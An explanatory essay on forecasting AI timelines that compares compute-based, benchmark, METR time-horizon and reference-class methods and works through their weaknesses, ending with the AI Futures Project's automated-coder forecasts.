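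The retrospective can check growth rates against measurements, but it can't yet check the forecast date. When Alexander calls the 2050s twenty years too late, he is comparing Cotra's forecast with current forecasts, many of which rest on the same kind of reasoning. The evidence since 2020 strongly supports the claim that more compute produces better models, but gives much less support to using the brain to estimate how much compute is enough.

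A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested instead that social pressure had more or less settled the answer in advance. In this view, if Cotra had assumed faster improvement in methods, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. The commenter points out that she moved her median to 2040 in 2022 mostly by rethinking other parts of the model, so she could have reached an earlier date before. Alexander replied that her source was the only usable study at the time and that almost everything else in the model was about right. The theory is hard to test, but it is a reason to ask forecasters what date their model gave before they adjusted it.

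### How fast methods are improving

The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about the same rate from the falling price of using open models, after adjusting for the falling price of hardware.

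More recently, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This higher figure includes the training that models receive after they have learned to predict text, which earlier estimates mostly missed. With compute itself growing fourfold a year, effective compute would grow tenfold every 13 months at the bottom of that interval and every five months at the top.

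The estimates are this uncertain because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and because tests become too easy before they can measure a long trend. Small samples can also produce absurd estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly rate continued, training efficiency would improve about 244-million-fold a year.

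The sources of the improvement are also unclear. Much of it may come from better training data, and some may come from designs whose advantage grows with scale. In one experiment, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times, though this is far beyond the range tested.

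If that is right, some of the gains credited to better methods come from using more compute. Forecasters usually multiply the two growth rates, as in the last column of the table above, and so assume that either could continue without the other. If growth in compute slowed, improvement in methods would probably slow too.

### What could slow the growth of compute

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examines four physical limits: electric power, chip manufacturing, data supply, and signal delays between chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that growth will probably continue until the end of the decade. It lists nervous investors, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

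Longer training runs are one of two sources of recent growth in computing power that are running out. Runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months by around 2027, beyond which a longer run probably isn't worthwhile. If runs stopped getting longer, the computing power used in training would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless companies added chips faster.

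Leading companies have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require the industry's investment, already close to $1 trillion, to more than double every year. That is feasible only if AI has started to make the whole economy grow much faster, as Hanson and Roodman thought possible.

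The gap may already be narrowing. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, by November 2026 Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold.

Investors' caution could slow the growth of computing power before any physical limit does. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that nobody will pay for a thousandfold increase at once. Investors will prefer to pay for about a tenfold increase and see the results before deciding whether to continue. Each round also takes longer as projects get larger, because companies must first build new data centres and perhaps new power plants.

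### Why compute arguments err in both directions

A forecast from hardware alone will tend to give dates that are too late, because it leaves out better methods. Cotra included them, but her estimate was still too low. In mid-2026, a year after its release, Grok 4 still had the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of, although the trend of fivefold annual growth would have predicted one about five times larger. Companies may have trained larger models without saying so. But Epoch AI also reports that AI's abilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, so somebody watching only compute would have missed much of the progress.

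The opposite error is to assume that compute alone is enough. Cotra's model gives the chance that a developer could afford the training run, which is not quite the chance that the run would work. Developers also need suitable data and ways of giving feedback on long tasks, and they may run into unforeseen obstacles. Cotra listed these as reasons for a later date, along with regulation and another AI winter. She also listed reasons for an earlier date, since developers might find a cheaper route, or a model might change the world while still being worse than people at many things. She guessed that these reasons roughly cancelled out.

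Grok 4 also illustrates this error. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI had pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but that testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI's methods were worse than its rivals'. If so, even a correct estimate of the compute needed for AGI would apply only to developers with methods as good as the estimate assumed.

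Forecasters can allow for part of this uncertainty by using ranges instead of single growth rates. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised Cotra's model as overconfident because it fixed the rates at which chip prices fall and methods improve. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Ranges would have given more weight to very early and very late dates, but would not have shown whether a brain's worth of compute is enough.

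## Arguing from benchmark scores and task length

Compute measures what developers put into an AI system. Forecasters can also measure how well the system performs, usually with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They can then plot each new model's score on the same benchmark by date. People often draw opposite conclusions from the same plot, partly because scores cannot exceed 100%.

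### Why scores flatten

ImageNet is a benchmark for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. From 2012 to 2017 researchers entered their programs in a yearly ImageNet competition. A program could make five guesses for each photograph and was marked right if any of them was correct. The table shows the best results among programs trained only on the competition's own photographs.

| Year | Share correct | Right answers per wrong answer | Log-odds |
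|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 83.6% | 5 | 1.63 |
| 2013 | 88.3% | 8 | 2.02 |
| 2014 | 93.3% | 14 | 2.63 |
| 2015 | 96.4% | 27 | 3.30 |
| 2016 | 97.0% | 32 | 3.48 |
| 2017 | 97.7% | 43 | 3.77 |

The last column, the log-odds, is the natural logarithm of the one before it. Unlike the percentage, it has no upper limit. Halving the errors adds roughly 0.7 to the log-odds, whether errors fall from 16% to 8% or from 2% to 1%. Chess Elo ratings work the same way.

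Between 2012 and 2014, the best score rose by 9.7 percentage points, but between 2015 and 2017 it rose by only 1.3. The log-odds rose by 1.00 in the first period and 0.47 in the second, so progress on this measure slowed by about half. The percentage-point gains shrank more because scores were near the ceiling, which makes progress appear to have almost stopped.

Log-odds can also mislead near the top of the scale. If the answer key were wrong for 2% of the photographs, a program that classified every photograph correctly would score only 98%, or 3.9 in log-odds. The 2017 result was already close to this limit. When errors are this rare, the score partly measures the quality of the answer key, and only a harder test can fix the problem.

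### How people misread the curve

Suppose a series of models gains one unit of log-odds a year on some benchmark. The score takes 2.2 years to climb from 10% to 50%, another 2.2 years to reach 90%, and 2.4 more to reach 99%. Ability improves at the same rate throughout, but the last nine points take longer than the forty before them. Forecasters who look only at that last stretch will see a plateau, and their timelines will tend to be too long.

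The opposite mistake is to treat the fast climb in the middle, when a benchmark score can rise by up to 25 points a year, as a measure of how fast AI in general is improving. In 2015, ImageNet programs overtook a practised person, who got about 5% of the photographs wrong. Like Deep Blue, they had only one skill, so anyone who took the result as a sign of broader ability would have expected general AI too soon.

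Benchmarks also tend to saturate quickly because their makers look for questions that current models can't answer. HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, for example, excluded questions that the best language models of the time got right. Models therefore start with low scores by design, and some of the later rise only shows that new models have different weaknesses from the models used to filter the questions.

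A company announcing a model also chooses which benchmark scores to publish, and it has little reason to include one that is no better than the previous model's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) describes an earlier selection, in the design of the benchmarks themselves. Because a benchmark usually needs answers that a computer can mark, its makers tend to choose clear-cut tasks and leave out the messiness of real work. Both kinds of selection make published progress look faster than progress in general.

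A forecaster can guard against these mistakes by looking at more than one test. If scores on a benchmark have stopped rising, a harder test of the same ability will show whether the models have stopped improving. If scores are rising quickly, a test of the same ability in an unfamiliar setting will show how far that ability carries over.

### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, the organisation that evaluates AI models, deals with the ceiling by changing the units. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes with a stated success rate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out METR's method, which goes like this:

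1. METR writes tasks, each with instructions and a program that marks the result. Its 2026 suite has 228, mostly in software engineering. In one of them, described by Understanding AI, a program that processes trades has to run faster without losing any of its functions. That takes human programmers about eight hours.
2. Software engineers attempt the tasks against the clock, typically about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one engineer an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks this didn't work, for instance because too few people succeeded, and METR uses an expert's figure.
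3. Each model attempts the tasks several times without human help.
4. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success, p, from the human time, t:

log(p/(1−p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

5. The task length at which the curve passes 50% is the model's 50% time horizon, and the length at which it passes 80% is its 80% time horizon.

In the formula, α is higher for more capable models, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time task length doubles. The table shows two hypothetical models with the same 50% horizon of 12 hours.

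| Length of task | Chance of success if β is 0.7 | Chance of success if β is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 81% |
| 4 hours | 75% | 65% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 23% | 33% |
| 167 hours (a month of work) | 7% | 18% |

The first model's 80% horizon is about three hours, and the second's is only about an hour. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls the 80% figure more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without checking it. Headlines usually give the 50% figure, which is always longer.

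The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon are the time the tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task several times, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, against about 60% if each attempt had been an independent draw from METR's curve. A model at its 50% horizon is therefore closer to being able to do half of the tasks of that length and unable to do the rest than to having an even chance on each one. For an employer, this is better than random failure, because a model that has done a task once is likely to succeed at it again.

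### Choosing which years to extrapolate

According to Understanding AI, GPT-2 could complete tasks that take people about two seconds, and GPT-5 could complete tasks of around three hours, about 5,400 times as long. The 50% horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Measured from 2024, it doubled about every four months.

A January 2026 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, shows how much this choice matters. The longest measured horizon at the time was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because progress might have sped up recently, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th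 percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR measured its horizon at about 12 hours. The table shows what someone in late November 2025 would have predicted for the end of 2026, 13 months later, starting from five hours and using three different stretches of the record.

| Period used | Doubling time | Predicted horizon at the end of 2026 |
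|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 18 hours |
| 2024 onwards | 4 months | 48 hours |
| Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 only | 2 months | About 450 hours |

Cotra's median implies a doubling time of nearly six months, which falls between those in the first two rows. By March she thought her median was much too conservative. She guessed that by the end of the year models would have horizons of over 100 hours on the kind of tasks METR uses, if anyone could still measure horizons that long.

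METR published new measurements in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon had doubled three times in a year, or once every four months. The trend since 2024 therefore predicted 2026 much better than the longer record did. Cotra's January forecast was too low, and her March guess looks too high. However, METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the old and new figures are not strictly comparable.

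A short period can reveal a change of pace, but it gives more weight to errors in each measurement. The third row shows how large this problem can be. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true horizon were at the bottom of that range, the model would be hardly better than its predecessor, and the two-month doubling time would be the result of measurement error.

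### From hours to years of work

People often extend the trend until it reaches a month or a year of human work, because a system that could do a year of a researcher's work on its own sounds close to AGI. Each doubling adds the same number of months, so the wait is

log₂(target ÷ current horizon) × doubling time

Starting from the 12 hours measured in February 2026, the results are:

| Target | Doublings needed | Wait if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Wait if it doubles every 4 months |
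|---|---|---|---|
| A month of work (167 hours) | 3.8 | 27 months, to May 2028 | 15 months, to May 2027 |
| A year of work (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 52 months, to June 2030 | 30 months, to August 2028 |

The starting point matters about as much as the slope here. The interval of 5.3 to 66 hours covers 3.6 doublings, so each projected date has a range of 15 months at the faster rate and 25 months at the slower one. If the projection instead starts from a work week in November 2026 and uses the doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal gives for METR's new measurements, it reaches a month of work in mid-2027 and a year of work in mid-2028.

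In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of claims about AI, calls this way of forecasting the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby may double its weight within months of birth, but nobody expects it to keep doubling until it leaves for college. Marcus is right that few exponential trends last. But his example works because everyone knows how much adults weigh, and people who forecast time horizons have no such reference class. The fallacy is therefore a reason to doubt the distant dates in the table, but not a reason to expect the trend to end at any particular earlier date. The limits on compute in the previous section are more useful for that.

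Cotra raises the opposite possibility, that long horizons may matter less than they seem to. Several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one small bug, because each step depends on the last, but teams nearly always divide a year-long project into milestones and assign them to different members. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning, others doing the pieces, and all of them keeping thorough records.

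She thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that workers can do each piece without understanding the whole might itself take two months. It might still work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, since agents are cheap and much more patient than people about documentation. If so, the wait for agents that can do a year of work would be much shorter than the table suggests, because the last few doublings would hardly matter.

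### How reliable the horizons are

The longest tasks matter most for judging the newest models, and there are few of them. METR's January 2026 update (METR, 2026) increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Cotra counts 19 tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time and four reliably, so success or failure on a handful of tasks can change the estimate a lot. The human times for long tasks are also more often guesses.

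The time horizon only postpones the ceiling problem it was meant to avoid. Once a model solves nearly every task in the suite, its results no longer establish the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. METR acknowledged in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to such choices. When METR (2026) corrected one mistake in its statistical method, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

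The same thing happened to a separate suite of tests that measures how long a task a model can do without writing out its reasoning first. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* could only place the model's 50% horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes, because the model had almost saturated the tests. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted horizons of about seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra seems to have covered several years of that trend within months.

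Another objection is that METR's numbers don't depend on task length as much as they appear to. *How to game the METR plot* took only each model's overall accuracy on the suite, assumed β was 0.7, and got the same steady exponential trend. That calculation ignores which tasks a model solved, so a model could fail the short ones and solve the long ones and still get the same horizon. In practice, models do much better on the short tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts AI difficulty well across METR's suite as a whole. Still, the criticism shows that the horizon is partly an ordinary accuracy score converted into more memorable units.

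Nguyen and Fithian then tested METR's assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from data on 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their estimates predicted results on tasks left out of the calculation better than METR's did. The correction changes the horizons of GPT-4-era models most, moving some outside METR's confidence intervals, and barely affects the strongest models.

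They don't dispute the exponential growth. They also found that direct estimates of each model's ability, without conversion into human time, match METR's plot almost exactly after rescaling. The plot can therefore be a good record of progress even where the hours on its axis are misleading. But nobody knows whether the relationship between task length and difficulty stays steady beyond the longest tasks in the suite, which take about 30 hours. If Cotra is right that long tasks are mostly bundles of shorter ones, difficulty might stop rising somewhere after that, and horizons would then grow rapidly without much gain in ability. If long tasks require something new, such as deciding what to work on, difficulty might rise steeply.

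The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between engineers would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, would raise them by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This is expected because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

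An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks, but METR hasn't published the data needed to check. If they did, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical engineer. The horizons of recent models would then be too low compared with those of older models, and progress would have been faster than the plot shows.

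The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. Among the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. Human time can also be a poor guide to how difficult a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time only weakly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR's plot is therefore good evidence about software, but applying it to the whole economy requires an assumption that METR doesn't make.

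### Tasks that need judgment

METR's latest capability report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. According to its full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks that a computer can't simply mark as right or wrong.

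The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers, but the models did worse on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these. In one, models designed new tests for evaluating AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

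These results bear on the dispute over whether AI's success in mathematics will carry over to AI research. Designing good tests for AI is part of AI research, and success at it is hard to define in advance. The models' failure supports the sceptics' claim that AI is lagging behind at this kind of work. But a result from one date can't show how fast the models are improving, and a score of zero is even less informative than a score of 100%. If no model has produced a useful test, even a large improvement can go undetected. Forecasters will learn more when METR has repeated the experiment with several generations of models. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI's effects to be gradual, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results, but thought that much more work was needed.

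### Naam's figures from inside the companies

Naam argues that METR's horizons and the forecasts built on them are far too high for real work, because AI companies' records of their own researchers' work show much shorter ones. METR's old plot ended with a model from May 2026, so Naam estimated horizons for later models with a common method that converts their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, into METR horizons.

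This gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the 80% horizon OpenAI measured on its own research tasks and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compares the same models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. For *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI advances extremely fast, the ratios are over 100. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

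OpenAI's own documents seem at first to disagree with each other. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. In November, a second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often coding agents finished research tasks of different lengths without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

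| Time a person would need | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI's September claim depends heavily on the qualifier "well-defined", and the November figures cover a wider range of researchers' work. OpenAI also described people as still central to AI development, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

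The November figures allow a rough check of Naam's account of OpenAI's data. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the two October success rates with each band taken at its midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% horizon is close to Naam's 12 minutes, which supports the account. The same method gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes for March.

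Between March and October, the 80% horizon grew by less than a third, as Naam's argument would predict, but the 50% horizon more than doubled. That is a doubling every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. Naam is right about the level, since 2.2 hours is about an eighteenth of the work week that METR measured for GPT-6 Astra. But the claim about slow growth depends on choosing the 80% horizon, which comes from extending the curve down to tasks of a few minutes, far below the two bands in the table.

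If OpenAI's 50% horizon keeps doubling every five months, it will reach a work week in about 21 months. In that case, Naam's evidence would delay a forecast based on METR's plot by a little under two years. If the 80% horizon is the right measure and keeps growing as slowly as it has, the delay would be much longer.

Naam lists three replies from critics:

- **The index may be a poor measure.** Converting ECI scores into METR horizons adds a step that could go wrong, and METR had not measured these models itself when Naam made the comparison. This could shrink the ratios. But METR's own later figure of a work week, at 50% success, is also far above OpenAI's 2.2 hours.
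- **Anthropic may be far ahead.** Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company has published less. The reply is hard to assess, since in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.
- **Some of the tasks may be impossible.** Real research includes ideas that don't work and jobs that need a permission or a piece of information that the agent doesn't have. People can't finish these unaided either.

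The point about impossible tasks matters most, because even a few of them can change the 80% horizon substantially. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible to finish without help, an agent would have to succeed at every remaining task to reach 80%. Counting only the possible tasks would raise the October 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44, and the March one from 13 minutes to about 19. The 80% horizon would then have doubled about every six months, and most of the evidence for slow growth would disappear.

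Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true share. A fifth is only an illustration, and even with that adjustment, 44 minutes is far below 26.7 hours. The correction therefore supports the growth rate in METR's plot much more than the level. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing how often its own researchers abandon tasks of the same length.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) offers less specific evidence. It concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's end-to-end AI research and development, though it is automating some components. That fits Naam's picture of impressive help with parts of the work, but it doesn't show how quickly the horizon is growing.

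## Comparing and combining reference classes

The history of electric factories suggests that AI will take decades to change the economy. METR's plot suggests that AI could do a year of software work by 2028, and Davidson's formula now gives AGI a 2.6% chance by 2036. Kahneman advises trying several reference classes and thinking further if their answers diverge.

Some of the divergence arises because these are forecasts of different events. The rest usually comes from a feature that one class has and another lacks. Mathematics moved fast partly because a computer can check a proof, and factories changed slowly partly because owners had to construct new buildings. Someone forecasting how soon AI will draft most legal contracts can ask which of these conditions applies, which is more useful than asking whether AI is "like" electricity. Law firms don't need new buildings, but no program can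 tell them whether a contract is good.

Manheim (2020), in *Multitudinous outside views*, argues that choosing a reference class requires some model of how the world works. One example is a forecast of Tesla's share price six months ahead, made when the price was $1,800. The price had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year, so its own history was a bad reference class, and other car makers were worse. But if share prices move more or less at random from their current level, the useful precedent is how much prices vary, and option prices already provide an estimate of that. Manheim reports beating other skilled forecasters on such questions just by using forecasts taken from option prices.

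Forecasting whether Kim Jong Un will stay alive is much harder than forecasting Tesla's share price. The reference class could be North Korean men of his age, his own family, dictators, or dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme. Only Kim belongs to the last class. Forecasting AI progress is closer to this example than to Tesla, since no model of AI progress is as well tested as the standard model of share prices.

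### Reference class tennis

Without an agreed model, people can choose whichever class gives the answer they already wanted. Yudkowsky complains that they then present the result as the outside view, claim the authority of research on good forecasters, and leave everyone else with the burden of proof. He points out that the outside view earned its reputation on cases such as predicting how late you will buy Christmas presents this year from how late you bought them in other years. He holds that if the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another, the argument is only an analogy.

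The rule is useful, but a varied class satisfies it too easily. Davidson's list of past technologies includes the atom bomb, antibiotics and the internet, and AI is probably no more unusual than the others. But because the list is so varied, its durations range from 15 to 148 years.

Reference class tennis is an argument in which each side answers the other's class with a different one, and neither can give a reason for its choice that the other accepts. Hanson and Yudkowsky did this in 2008 when they debated on Hanson's blog whether a single AI project could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson compared AI to the jumps in economic growth that came with farming and industry. Farming and industry had spread through many people and places, so he expected AI's gains to be widely shared too. Yudkowsky replied that the resemblance was superficial, because neither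 farms nor factories could redesign the minds that ran them. He compared AI instead to the emergence of human intelligence, when fairly modest changes to a primate brain led to an enormous increase in ability.

Both reference classes have very few members, and neither man could use his to show that the other's was wrong. The debate was productive only where they argued about mechanisms, such as how easily one project's improvements would leak to its competitors.

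In 2020, Manheim guessed that Hanson would by then class AI with supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet attracted much investment. That class suggests a modest effect, while Hanson's earlier class, growth modes, suggests an economy that doubles every few weeks, so two classes favoured by the same person could support opposite forecasts. AI no longer fits the newer class, because it has since attracted more investment than almost any technology in history.

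### A checklist

Five checks catch most of the faults in the comparisons people make about AI.

1. Name the members. This catches a class that is really one vivid example with a plural name. Someone who says that AI belongs with "overhyped technologies" should be able to list them. Garvy's class of AI booms had two members.
2. Include the failures, and the successes that people no longer call AI. This catches survivorship bias and the AI effect.
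3. Fix the class before seeing its answer. This catches reference class tennis. The UK's transport department did it by setting its categories before any promoter applied for money.
4. Move the boundaries and recompute. This catches a forecast that depends on one arbitrary choice, such as the year from which Davidson's method starts counting failures.
5. Ask what the class would have predicted for the last three years. This catches a rate that no longer holds, such as the yearly 1 in 170 for mathematical conjectures, which reflects only human work.

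The third check is the hardest to apply to AI, because anyone who has followed the debate already knows roughly what each familiar class implies. A partial substitute is to give some weight to the class an opponent would choose before working out its forecast.

### How much weight to give each class

Suppose three classes survive these checks and imply a 3%, 20% and 70% chance of AGI by 2036. Weighted equally, they average 31%. A forecaster who favors the first class and weights the three at 60%, 30% and 10% gets 15%. Nearly half of that 15% comes from the class with the smallest weight, because 10% of 70% is 7%. Dropping the least plausible class can therefore change the forecast far more than adjusting the weights of the others.

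Averaging also has drawbacks. The 31% matches none of the three views, and it hides a disagreement between the classes that further thought might settle. Manheim accepts that an average of several models usually beats a single model, but thinks it is better to work out what can be learned from each one. One commenter on the post added that classes should get less weight if they are fragile, barely applicable, or closely related to another class already in the average. Overlap between classes is easy to overlook, and it matters a lot in the most detailed public forecasts of AI.

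### Three anchors for one milestone

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes its forecasts and their inputs. Its members include Kokotajlo, the critic of the phrase "outside view". The group's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

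Early in 2026 the group used METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought the group's forecasts forward by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The forecasts changed partly because new models had kept to the faster trend. But Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change came from his judgment rather than from the trend, and it removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if the horizon doubles every four months.

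In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two more anchors:

- Coding speed-up is how many times faster AI makes the software engineers at AI companies.
- Revenue is what the leading AI developer earns in a year. It had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the group extended that relationship and guessed how much a company with an automated coder would earn.

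The speed-up calculation needs three numbers. These are Kokotajlo's:

1. AI now makes engineers 2 times as fast, an excess of 1 over working without it.
2. An automated coder would make them 20 times as fast, an excess of 19.
3. The excess doubles every 5 months.

Going from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19), or about 4.25 doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months, or from mid-August 2026 to May 2028.

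The fourth check on the list, moving the boundaries, is easy to apply here. The table changes one input at a time.

| Speed-up now | Speed-up needed | Doubling time of the excess | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | September 2028 |
| 2x | 20x | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4x | 20x | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 20x | 5 months | May 2029 |
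| 1.04x | 20x | 5 months | May 2030 |

The alternatives all come from the group's own discussion. Its full model put the finish at a 32-times speed-up, but this figure hardly matters. The present speed-up matters much more, and the evidence for it is poor. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 times in April 2026. With time horizons, forecasters have a decent measurement of the starting point and have to guess the finish, whereas with speed-ups it is mainly the starting point they have to guess.

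The doubling time also depends on Anthropic's surveys. The reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 rose twelvefold and doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model in the later survey, Mythos Preview, was ahead of the long-run trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to 5 months out of deference to colleagues. The two surveys are also hard to compare, because the earlier figure was a median from a group drawn from the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one was a geometric mean. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier Anthropic survey was little evidence about overall risk, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty people have in estimating such things. The group assumed that staff exaggerate, but that their exaggeration hasn't grown much.

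A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog trusted revenue least of the three, because some of the money comes from companies' trial projects and from computing deals financed by the suppliers. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Growth in the total would have sped up even if neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's had, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's share was rising. The AI Futures Project used five- to sevenfold growth for the leading developer because it expected a slowdown.

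### Same anchors, different forecasts

Each of the three forecasters chose their own weights. All of them gave the most weight to coding speed-up, because its required value is clearer than those of the other two and its growth looks closer to a steady exponential than the growth of the time horizon. They then adjusted the model's output by judgment. These are the results, assuming that only technical limits slow AI down.

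| Forecaster | 10% chance of an automated coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

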